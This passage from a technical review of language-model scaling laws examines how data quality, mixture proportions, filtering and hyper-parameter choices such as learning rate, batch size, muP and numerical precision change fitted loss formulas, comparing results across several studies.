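Subramanyam's team checked their method by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, for clean and damaged versions of the same documents. The embeddings became steadily less similar as the noise increased. This confirms that the swaps destroy meaning, but poor web pages are rarely damaged in this way. A spam page or a product listing is usually fluent and full of patterns that a model can learn, even if they are of little use on the test text. Real corpora also differ in topic, genre and duplication all at once. The effect of a filter also depends on the data it is applied to. Muennighoff and colleagues found that removing duplicates and high-perplexity text helped mainly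 on noisy datasets.

The experiments also do not show how to assign a Q to a real corpus. C4 has Q = 1 only because the team started from it. Their guide for practitioners recommends choosing a trusted reference set, picking indicators of deficiency, and weighting them by importance or by preliminary tests. Two careful developers could follow this guide and give the same corpus different scores.

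Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, studied naturally occurring differences in data quality. They ranked 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text by the average score of two quality classifiers and divided them into six bands, from the top 5% down to the bottom 20%. In their formula, each band has its own density of information, and a model extracts less from a band with each repetition of that band. The total information, which also depends on model size, predicts performance through a single power law. The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The mean error was 0.15% for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens.

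That is much stronger evidence than a test on scrambled documents. It shows that a fit to small runs can guide the choice of a mixture for a larger one, including how often to repeat the best text. But the "loss" here is converted from accuracy on five benchmarks, and the fit relies on the assumption that a band with better classifier scores has a higher density. The six densities are also specific to those two classifiers and that crawl, so they can't be used as values for another corpus.

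### Mixture proportions as inputs

When a dataset combines known sources, developers can avoid scoring quality and use the proportions themselves. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, write h₁ to h_k for the shares of k sources and propose an "additive" law:

L = E + 1/(C₁·h₁^g₁ + … + C_k·h_k^g_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants C and g describe how much each source helps on a particular test domain, so a different test domain needs a new fit. Only the constant part of the loss depends on the mixture, except in the "joint" law, where the coefficients A and B also depend on it while α and β stay fixed.

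It makes sense for the mixture to appear in the constant term, because even an unlimited model with unlimited text learns to predict the mixture it trains on. If the test text is different, more parameters or tokens cannot fully close the gap. Quality, in the sense of fit to the test data, therefore affects the floor of the loss, which an effective-token formula leaves unchanged.

The team fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources, and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The additive law's error ranged from 0.3% on C4 to 4.5% on Wikipedia and averaged 1.4%, compared with 1.3% for the joint law. Letting the exponents vary with the mixture reduced the average error to 1.2% but slightly worsened predictions for models that also process images, and the team kept the exponents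 fixed.

The best mixture depended on the target. Shukor's team trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss across the seven sources, and another on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality instruction text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the first scored 32% and the second 37%. A model trained on the sources in their standard proportions scored 25%. The scores differed even though the quality of each source was the same in all three runs.

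With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33. Ten to twenty mixtures were enough to fit them, but each new source adds constants that must also be fitted, so neither law can predict the value of a dataset absent from the fitting runs. The choice of formula also remains unsettled. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a law whose recommended mixtures, in all four settings tested, gave lower test perplexity than those of four earlier methods, including Shukor's additive law.

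Shukor and colleagues assumed an endless supply of fresh text from every source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, dropped that assumption for a scarce target source mixed with plentiful generic text:

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

Here h is the target's share of the training tokens, and D_T is the effective number of target tokens after a discount for repetition like the one from 2023. The constant τ is an exchange rate, the number of generic tokens that one target token is worth. Sevilla asked for something close to this with his example of Reddit and Wikipedia, but τ holds only for loss on the target domain.

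In more than 2,000 runs, with models of up to 805 million parameters, scarce text could usefully be repeated far more times in a mixture than on its own. German text mixed with English, for example, could be repeated 15 to 20 times before further repetition stopped helping, because the English text kept supplying fresh tokens. The runs also confirmed for language models that the best filter depends on the training budget. The top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% gave a lower loss. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, because the model had by then seen the top 1% too many times.

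### Quality in the data term alone

The formulas that convert data quality into effective tokens are based on the assumption that quality affects loss mainly through the data term. If quality only multiplies D by q, the irreducible loss stays the same, so a model trained on enough poor text will match one of the same size trained on good text. The exponents also stay the same, so using better text is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

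The assumption also determines how the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens changes with data quality. Replacing B with B/q^β in the solution from the first section multiplies the best model size by q^(β/(α+β)) and divides the number of tokens by the same factor. With the constants from the 2024 refit, if each token is worth twice as much, the best model has 1.43 times the parameters and trains on 0.70 times the tokens, whatever the compute budget. Testing this requires runs that vary N, D and the dataset together. Ardalani and colleagues did such runs on 23 versions of a web crawl, and all five constants changed.

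## What happens when the law is refitted on different datasets

In the largest experiment of this kind, Ardalani and colleagues fitted the whole two-input law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, separately to each of their datasets.

### The QualityPajama experiment

The team built QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets derived from about 3 trillion tokens of English web text. They started from a nearly raw crawl so that any differences would come from their own processing. For the 14 filtered datasets, they applied a perplexity filter, then removed offensive pages, then removed pages with placeholder text or computer code, keeping the text from each stage. They then split the text by PageRank, a score based on the links to a page, or removed duplicates at four levels of strictness. They also sorted deduplicated text by sentence length. The other nine datasets contain synthetic text. A language model rewrote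 web pages as encyclopedia-style articles, question-and-answer lists or textbook chapters, which the team used alone or mixed with natural text.

They trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all. For the filtered datasets, the models had 100 million to 8 billion parameters and saw 100 million to 40 billion tokens. For the synthetic ones, the limits were 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Every run made a single pass over its data, with the same architecture, tokenizer, batch size and peak learning rate. The team measured loss on text from the original crawl and on 16 English domains of the Pile, so all the datasets faced the same tests. (The formula at the start of the paper attaches α to the data and β to the parameters. The constants below follow the paper's figures, which use the notation of this reference.)

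Removing offensive pages raised α from 0.26 to 0.44 and lowered β from 0.23 to 0.18. Further filtering lowered α again, first to 0.39 after the formatting filter. It then fell to 0.30 when the team kept only pages with high PageRank, or to 0.34 when they instead removed exact duplicates.

The team also could not predict the exponents from simple statistics of the text. Some theories link these exponents to Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Across the filtered datasets, the Zipf exponent had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

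The constants also depend on the test text. For each constant, the team ranked the datasets by their fitted values on each validation set and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the filtered datasets, the average agreement was only 0.32 to 0.46, depending on the constant. For the synthetic datasets, it was 0.54 for E and 0.76 to 0.91 for the other constants. A developer who ranks filters by their fitted β may therefore get a different order on legal text than on books.

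Some of the variation in the fitted constants between datasets may come from the fitting procedure. Datasets with a larger exponent nearly always had a larger coefficient too, which also happens when a fit cannot separate the two. In 59% of 299 pairings of a training set with a test set, the standard fit put E below 0.1, which is implausibly low for real text. Pulling E towards an estimate based on word frequencies cut that share to 3.3%, but the differences between datasets remained.

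### Two curves that cross

Two of the filtered datasets illustrate how the order can reverse as scale grows. One has passed only the perplexity filter, and the other has also passed the later filters and contains only pages with high PageRank. With unlimited model size, the parameter term vanishes and the fitted curves are

Lightly filtered: L = 0.35 + 1,537/D^0.23

High PageRank: L = 0.36 + 210/D^0.161

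At 40 billion tokens, the curves give 5.95 for the lightly filtered text and 4.49 for the high-PageRank text. Ignoring the small difference in E, the two curves meet where

D^(0.23 − 0.161) = 1,537/210, so D ≈ 3 trillion tokens

At the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the lightly filtered text is ahead, at 1.77 against 1.94.

The crossing lies about 80 times beyond the longest run on filtered text, and its position is very uncertain. The published 0.23 could be rounded from anything between 0.225 and 0.235, and that range alone moves the crossing between roughly 0.5 and 30 trillion tokens. The predicted losses are also unrealistically high. With the parameter term added, the lightly filtered curve gives a loss of 8.6 for an 8-billion-parameter model at 40 billion tokens, where 2 to 3 would be usual. The team may have averaged each constant separately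 over the validation sets, in which case the averages need not describe any real curve. A table in the appendix gives α and β for the same dataset as 0.35 and 0.25, instead of 0.26 and 0.23. The example shows how a crossover works but doesn't predict where one will occur.

The same caution applies to the compute savings that Ardalani and colleagues estimated from their curves. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and cut the estimated compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. The strictest deduplication cut it by a factor of 300. The plot behind these estimates runs from 10^21 operations, about half the compute of the largest run on filtered text, to 10^35. Mixtures of synthetic and natural text beat either alone, and the best ratio changed with compute.

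### Do rankings change in trained models?

A more direct check is to train models of several sizes on many datasets and count how often the ranking of the datasets changes. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the datasets by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that ranked higher at 150 million parameters also ranked higher at 1 billion. Training the smaller models took about 2% of the compute used for the larger ones.

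Up to a fifth of the pairs therefore changed order, but not all of these are true crossovers. Accuracy across repeated 1-billion-parameter runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so chance alone can reverse a close pair.

Ardalani and colleagues recommend ranking datasets by their scaling curves because small experiments can mislead. In DataDecide, however, none of eight methods of extrapolating curves led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. Fitting a curve captures the trend but also introduces error, which seems to have cancelled the benefit over this range. The result provides little evidence about curves that cross at scales thousands of times larger.

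Some changes in how datasets rank as scale grows are real. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows in text-selection experiments that the best share of text to keep changes predictably with scale, even when no text repeats. Goyal's team had found a similar shift for image–caption data, but repetition caused much of it.

### Tokens per parameter

If α and β differ between datasets, so does the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. Ardalani and colleagues calculated this split for Llama 3.1's compute budget, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Across their datasets, the best number of parameters varied by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182.

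That budget is about 20,000 times the compute of the largest run on filtered text, and the differences grow along the way. Under the two-input law, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^(b−a), where a and b are the exponents for the best N and D. The published value of b − a is 0.045 for the lightly filtered text and 0.402 after the removal of offensive pages. Between the largest run and Llama 3.1, the gap between these two datasets therefore widens by a factor of

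20,000^(0.402 − 0.045) ≈ 34

Most of a 182-fold difference could therefore come from extrapolating beyond the range of the data. A developer has good reason to refit the split after a major change of dataset, but not to expect a difference that large.

### Noise in machine translation

The stable data exponent that Bansal and colleagues found in translation seems to contradict QualityPajama. They used a different formula, for a model of fixed size:

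L = k·(1/D + c)^p

When data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than c and the loss is roughly k/D^p, so p corresponds to β. As D grows, the loss levels off at k·c^p.

For the filtering test, the team took 750 million English–German sentence pairs from the web and compared them with two filtered versions. One exponent, 0.278, fitted all three. The coefficient k fell from 2.50 for the unfiltered text to 2.13 with the better filter. In the range where data are scarce, unfiltered text therefore needs

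(2.50/2.13)^(1/0.278) ≈ 1.8

times as many pairs to match the filtered text. All three versions levelled off at nearly the same loss, 0.98 to 0.99. Here an effective-token formula works well.

Artificial noise barely changed the exponent but raised the floor, the level at which the loss stops falling. The team replaced characters, deleted words or mismatched sentences. The fitted floor was 0.87 for clean pairs, 1.00 with noise in the source sentences and 1.98 with noise in the translations. More data of the same kind could not close those gaps, at least for a model of that size. Back-translated pairs, which are partly machine-written, had both a higher floor and a lower exponent, about 0.19 against 0.27 for human translations. The team suggests that independent errors average out over many examples, while a translation model repeats the same mistakes.

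The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. In the QualityPajama plots, β stays in a narrow range, 0.15 to 0.18, for all the filtered datasets except the lightly filtered one. The parameter exponent α varies much more, but Bansal's formula has no counterpart to it. Bansal and colleagues required a shared exponent within each comparison and showed that it fitted well, while Ardalani's team left every constant free and interpreted the differences. Since a higher coefficient can offset a higher exponent, both kinds of fit may describe the same runs almost equally well. Fitting QualityPajama both ways and comparing the errors on held-out runs would be a fairer test.

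### Predicting one dataset's loss from another's

A developer who has already fitted a law to one dataset may not need to start again for the next. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, paired models that had the same N and D but different training data. They found that one loss predicts the other:

L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the corresponding irreducible losses. The formula takes the part of the first loss that scale can still remove, L₀ − E₀, raises it to the power κ, multiplies it by K and adds E₁.

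For example, the fit from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to StarCoder, a collection of computer code, has K = 0.63, κ = 1.10, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁ = 0.85. If a model reaches a loss of 2.50 on FineWeb-Edu, a model of the same size trained on as much code should reach

0.63 × (2.50 − 1.97)^1.10 + 0.85 ≈ 1.16

The evidence comes from 528 models, 88 for each of six datasets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the largest compute used in the fit. Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so the exponents differed by at most about 13%, even between code and English. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

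To measure the saving, the team used only eight of the 88 runs on a new dataset. A separate law fitted to those eight explained between 45% and 98% of the variation in loss across all 88 runs, depending on the dataset. An existing law translated with the same eight runs explained about 99% on every dataset, as did a law fitted to all 88.

Predictions for benchmarks were less accurate. The table shows the average error when using eight small runs to predict the test loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model on a new dataset. Test loss here means the loss on the correct answer to each multiple-choice question. The two loss-to-loss methods also used a large model already trained on FineWeb-Edu.

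| Benchmark | From the old training loss | From the old test loss | Trend against compute | Separate scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% |

Predicting from the old training loss was the most dependable method, although a simple trend line was nearly as dependable on three of the four benchmarks. The old test loss is noisy, which probably explains the 23% error.

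If L₁ always falls when L₀ falls, as the formula implies, the N and D that minimize L₀ for a given compute budget also minimize L₁. The best model size is then the same for every dataset, whereas QualityPajama implied a 14-fold range. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that this roughly holds for their six datasets. They used a coupled law in the style of Kaplan's, with E added, because the additive form does not keep its shape under the translation. When they fitted the additive two-input law instead, the exponent a ranged from 0.45 for code to 0.50 for most of the web text. At the compute of Llama 3.1, those constants imply about 10 tokens per parameter for FineWeb-Edu and about 105 for StarCoder. The additive law therefore gives roughly a tenfold difference even for a switch from web pages to code, while the coupled law with the translation implies no difference.

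All of these models used the same architecture and hyper-parameters. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined whether such choices matter, using over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They compared each model's loss on one text with its loss on another. Changing the pre-training data substantially moved the curve relating the two losses. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved it only slightly, and model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect.

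Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on a benchmark, whatever their architecture. This helps with pooling runs across studies, because the curve relating training loss to test loss would need refitting only when the data change. Architecture may still affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given training loss.

### Changes that should leave the law alone

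Loss-to-loss prediction still requires a few runs on the new dataset. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these runs in *Meta-Scaling Laws*. They treat the new dataset as a transformed version of the old one and ask how much useful information the transformation destroys.

A reversible transformation destroys no information. Any predictor for the original data also works on the transformed data once the transformation is undone, so the lowest achievable loss is the same. Han's team argue that α and β stay the same too. In their experiments, reversible scrambling of text, images and speech produced nearly the same scaling curves as the original data. However, the argument only covers what a predictor could achieve, and a network of limited size may never learn to undo the transformation. For example, encryption is reversible, but nobody would expect a model to learn as quickly from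 encrypted text as from the original.

For irreversible changes, the team define the information resolution ρ as the share of the input's information about the target that survives. It is 1 if nothing is lost. Their law is

L = E + λ·(1 − ρ)^μ + A/N^α + ρ^(−ν)·B/D^β

Losing information raises the data term, as in the Q law of Subramanyam's team, but it also raises the floor. The constants λ (κ in the paper), μ and ν come from experiments on the old dataset, so a forecast for the new one needs only ρ. The table compares the forecasts with constants fitted to real runs.

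| Test | ρ | β, measured | β, predicted | E, measured | E, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality, added noise | 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 2.65 | 2.78 |
| Hospital mortality, added noise | 0.50 | 0.244 | 0.251 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Hospital mortality, added noise | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 5.14 | 4.78 |
| Web text to hospital discharge summaries | 0.54 | 0.325 | 0.321 | 4.41 | 4.00 |
| ImageNet photographs, coarser pixels | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.225 | 4.46 | 4.32 |
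| ImageNet photographs, added noise | 0.75 | 0.252 | 0.277 | 2.73 | 2.93 |

Han and colleagues report that they recover β to within 3%. Their table shows this accuracy for two of the six tests, and the errors for ImageNet are 14% and 10%. The measured values of E are also uncertain, because an appendix gives 4.15 instead of 5.14 for the noisiest hospital data.

The predicted change in β is also hard to explain. In the formula, ρ^(−ν) only multiplies B, so refitting the two-input law to the predicted losses should give the same β. The team acknowledge in an appendix that the factor leaves β unchanged and that any new exponent depends on how the refit is constrained.

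The test on discharge summaries is the only one in which both the old and new datasets are text. The old β, from a collection of web pages, was 0.33, so assuming no change would have been about as accurate as the forecast. The forecast for E was more informative. It predicted a rise from 2.80 to 4.00, about three quarters of the measured increase.

The team estimated ρ for this test by comparing how much gzip compressed the two collections. More compressible text gets a lower ρ and so a higher predicted floor. But such text is usually easier to predict, which should lower the floor, and one successful test does not show which effect will dominate elsewhere. The team warn that the estimate can fail when the new dataset contains information that the old one lacks. They also doubt that it would work for a transfer from ordinary text to source code, although loss-to-loss prediction worked for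 that transfer with eight small runs on the new data.

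## Hyper-parameters: fix them, tune them or put them in the formula

The QualityPajama runs and the runs behind loss-to-loss prediction kept the same hyper-parameters throughout, so a dataset could look worse only because those settings suited it badly. Researchers have studied two settings most closely: the learning rate, η, and the batch size, b, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each optimiser step. If η is too low, the model learns too little in the available steps, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and training can fail. For a given N and D, the loss plotted against η is therefore roughly U-shaped, and the best η changes as models and datasets grow.

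Write L(N, D, η, b) for the final loss. A researcher who fixes the settings at η₀ and b₀ fits L(N, D, η₀, b₀), and the constants describe that one choice. A researcher who tunes the settings at every scale fits the lowest loss available:

L*(N, D) = min L(N, D, η, b), taken over η and b

If every run is tuned, the law can leave out the hyper-parameters, because it describes the lowest loss the rest of the recipe can reach. It predicts the loss of a large run only if the developer uses the best settings for that run, and finding them by trial is too expensive. A researcher can also keep the learning rate η and batch size b in the formula. The researcher can then fit the law to badly tuned runs and predict their losses, but the formula needs a term that rises once η is too high, and a term like A/N^α only falls as its variable grows.

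### When fixed settings are enough

Su, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, argued for fixing the hyper-parameters. They found that the batch size, learning rate and schedule affect how fast a model learns but not its final loss, provided that the values are reasonable and the model trains to convergence on fresh text. Under those conditions, one set of values works for every model size. They estimated the constants of a Kaplan-style law from models of 1 to 60 million parameters, then predicted the loss curves of models with up to 33 billion.

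Developers usually stop large runs well before convergence. To predict the loss at an earlier step, Su's team set the learning rate to its best value and corrected for the batch size. In their formula, S steps with batch size b achieve as much as

S_min = S/(1 + b_c/b)

steps with an extremely large batch. The constant b_c is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. It changes with the loss.

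Fixed hyper-parameters distort the scaling law for runs that stop early, because they suit some model sizes better than others. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists tuning as one reason Kaplan's and Hoffmann's recommendations differ.

### Rules for the best learning rate and batch size

Tuning at every scale starts with a grid of settings for each small model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) swept both settings for models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and widened each grid until the best values no longer fell at its edge. It then fitted rules to those values and used the predicted settings to train models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

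The developers of DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese model released in November 2023, made both settings depend on compute alone. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives their rules as

η = 0.3118·C^−0.1250 and b = 0.2920·C^0.3271

DeepSeek's scaling experiments covered eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations. The results imply that training with ten times the compute requires about 2.1 times the batch size and three quarters of the learning rate.

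A rule in C can't distinguish a small model trained on a lot of text from a large model trained on little. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, separated the two inputs. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and fitted what they call the Step Law:

η = 1.79·N^−0.713·D^0.307 and b = 0.58·D^0.571

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the best learning rate is about 0.0016. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, it is about 0.00016. Both runs use 6 × 10^20 operations, so DeepSeek's rule, which depends only on compute, gives 0.0008 for both. Such a rule works only for developers who always divide their compute between parameters and tokens in the same way.

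Li's team left the 1-billion-parameter, 100-billion-token case out of the fit and trained 120 models at that scale with different settings. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best of the 120, compared with 0.93% for DeepSeek's. The Step Law also did well on data mixes that differed from the original, with its settings coming within 0.25% of the lowest loss even when code made up 57% of the text.

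Part of its advantage over the older rules comes from the learning-rate schedule. Li's team always lowered the rate to 0.00001 by the end of training, whereas many developers lower it to a tenth of its peak. Under the second schedule, a high peak also means a high final rate, which hurts the last stage of training and makes a lower peak look best. A rule for the peak rate therefore holds only for a particular schedule.

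### Why a refit found smaller exponents

Lucas Lingle, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, a series of blog posts, fitted rules of the same form and at first found a much weaker dependence on data:

η ∝ N^−0.589·D^0.100 and b ∝ N^−0.094·D^0.300

The fit used 15 pairs of N and D, with 42 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each, or 630 runs. Neighbouring learning rates on the grid differed by a factor of two. Each model size had three amounts of text, which spanned a factor of four. Over that range, the Step Law raises the best learning rate by a factor of only

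4^0.307 ≈ 1.53

which is less than one step on the grid. For four of the five model sizes, the best rate on the grid was the same for all three amounts of text, so the fit had little movement to detect.

In seven of the 15 pairs, the best batch size was the smallest one tested, so the true optimum may have been lower. All seven pairs had relatively little text, and overestimating the best batch size for small datasets makes the exponent on D too small. The runs also followed fixed compute budgets. Within each budget, larger models always received less text, which makes the effects of N and D harder to separate.

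More runs, larger datasets and resampling the data didn't raise the exponents much. Lingle then started again with five model sizes, four dataset sizes and every combination of the two. This time neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of √2, as in the Step Law experiments, and the smallest batch was half as large as before. Lingle's new table lists the best settings from 1,820 runs, and a regression on its 20 rows gives

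η ∝ N^−0.49·D^0.24 and b ∝ D^0.56

The exponents on D are now close to the Step Law's 0.307 and 0.571. The earlier additions included combinations outside the fixed budgets but didn't raise the exponents, which suggests that the coarse grid was the main reason they were low. The exponent on N is still well short of the Step Law's −0.713. Lingle attributes that difference to using the same width-to-depth ratio in every model.

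Recovering an exponent on small runs didn't guarantee a good forecast. For a model with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Lingle's predicted learning rate was more than four times the best one. After 1,456 further runs with a different architecture and a different form of weight decay, the error was at least as large. The forecast finally improved when Lingle removed the trainable scale parameters from the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the network's internal signals steady. The predicted rate was then about 0.0003, and a sweep at full size found the lowest loss at 0.00024.

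### Whether more data calls for a higher or lower rate

The Step Law raises the learning rate as D grows, but some earlier rules lower it. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found both patterns in one set of runs. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. When they tuned both settings together, they got

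η ∝ N^−0.417·D^0.086 and b ∝ N^0.145·D^0.460

With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell as D grew. A likely explanation is that more data favours a larger batch, which averages out more of the noise in each step and so allows a higher learning rate. A developer who can't change the batch size, perhaps because of the hardware, should therefore not use the rule for jointly tuned settings.

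The table shows how much each rule changes the settings when one input grows tenfold and the other stays the same.

| Rule | Learning rate, 10 times the parameters | Learning rate, 10 times the tokens | Batch size, 10 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | × 0.75 | × 0.75 | × 2.1 |
| Step Law | × 0.19 | × 2.0 | × 3.7 |
| Lingle, 630 runs | × 0.26 | × 1.3 | × 2.0 |
| Lingle, 1,820 runs | × 0.32 | × 1.7 | × 3.6 |
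| OpenEuroLLM | × 0.38 | × 1.2 | × 2.9 |

The rules for batch size agree better than those for the learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues also found the best batch size easier to predict. Their fits explained 94% of its variation, compared with 79% for the best learning rate. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which they kept out of the fit, the predictions were off by 10% for batch size and 28% for the learning rate, measured against optima taken from a smooth surface fitted to the losses.

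The best hyper-parameter values also depend on other choices in the training recipe. Lingle found that with Muon, a newer optimiser, the exponent for batch size fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 and the effect of D on the learning rate changed sign. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best weight decay, λ, depends on the other settings. The quantity to control is b/(ηλD), roughly the share of training over which the optimiser averages its updates, and its best value follows a power law in D/N. A rule for η fitted with λ held constant, as in the Step Law, may therefore fail when λ changes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its fitted rule depended strongly on the choice of formula and on the text used to measure the loss.

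### The cost of reusing a small model's learning rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, measured how much a wrong learning rate costs a model with 707 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For learning rates below the best value, η*, their results closely follow

extra loss ≈ 0.010 × (ln(η/η*))²

if their logarithms are natural ones. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty for a given error would be about twice as large.

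Suppose a developer finds the best rate for a model a quarter of that size, with 177 million parameters, and reuses it for the large one with the same data and batch size. At a fixed batch size, Ajroldi's team found that the best rate falls roughly as N^−0.53. The reused rate is therefore 4^0.53 ≈ 2.1 times too high, and the penalty is

0.010 × (0.53 × ln 4)² ≈ 0.005

A difference that small can matter, since closing a gap of 0.0053 took 13.7% more compute in Yang's experiments. The actual harm could be greater, because the estimate assumes that doubling the best learning rate does no more harm than halving it, and high rates can also make training unstable.

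The penalty grows with the size of the jump. A researcher who tunes the learning rate at N₀ and fixes it for all larger models is in effect measuring

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + 0.010 × (0.53 × ln(N/N₀))²

If N₀ is 707 million, the last term reaches 0.015 at ten times that size. With the constants from the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's law, the parameter term falls from 0.401 to 0.180 over that range. If the fit attributed the penalty to model size, the parameter term would appear to fall only to 0.195 and the estimate of α would be 0.31 instead of 0.348, so poor tuning would look like a model family that benefits less from scale.

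A fitted rule for the learning rate reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues found that the best rate bends upwards at larger scales, away from the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. When they extrapolated to the 707-million-parameter model from smaller models, using about a fifth of its training compute, the predicted rate was too low and training took 7.9% more compute. When they instead predicted the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step turns the weights relative to their size, the extra compute fell to 2.2%.

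### Maximal update parametrization

Another way to carry a learning rate from a small model to a large one is to change how the model is built so that the best learning rate is the same at both sizes. Greg Yang and colleagues introduced this method, called maximal update parametrization or μP, in 2021.

Each unit in a hidden layer of width d adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the sum grows as √d. Giving each weight a variance proportional to 1/d keeps the sum the same size in a wider layer. During training, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η per step. These changes all respond to the same inputs, so they tend to add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's output shifts by an amount proportional to η × d. Doubling the width therefore doubles the shift at the same learning rate,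 and dividing the rate by d keeps the shift constant.

In practice, a developer takes these steps:

1. Build a narrow version of the target model.
2. Set the variance of the starting weights in the hidden layers in proportion to 1/d, in both models.
3. Train the narrow model at several learning rates and keep the best one.
4. Divide that rate by the ratio of the two widths for the hidden layers of the target model.

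For example, if the best learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, the hidden layers of a model 16 times as wide (4,096) should use 0.004/16 = 0.00025. Layers such as the embeddings follow different rules, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that training can become unstable if the embeddings' learning rate is too low.

Dividing the learning rate by width d implies an exponent on model size N that can be compared with the fitted rules. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows roughly as d³, so the rate scales as N^−0.33. If only width grows, N grows as d² and the rate scales as N^−0.5. Ajroldi's −0.417 and Lingle's later −0.49 lie between those values, while the Step Law's −0.713 is steeper than both. The comparison is rough because the fitted rules apply one rate to all layers.

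According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have tested μP on ordinary transformers of up to 10 billion parameters. With μP, a researcher can use one base learning rate for a whole family of widths and stay close to the tuned law, which makes fixing the setting much less risky. But the original method covers only width and does not cover how the rate should change with D. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts weight decay.

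*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method to depth, batch size and training length. Adding tokens by training for more steps lowered the best learning rate, but adding them by enlarging the batch hardly changed it. This fits Ajroldi's finding that the effect of D depends on how the batch size changes.

### Numerical precision as an input

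A setting is easier to put in the formula if more of it always helps. Numerical precision, the number of bits that store each value during training, is one such setting. Fewer bits make training cheaper but introduce rounding errors. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treated low precision as a loss of effective parameters:

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. With P fixed, this multiplies N by a constant, so it only rescales the coefficient A. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted poorly for the smallest floating-point formats. These formats divide their bits between an exponent, which sets the range of values, and a mantissa, which sets how finely the format divides that range. The 2025 law adds a separate term to the two-input law:

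L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + (D^β/N^α) × log₂(K)/(γ·(x + 0.5)^δ·(m + 0.5)^ν)

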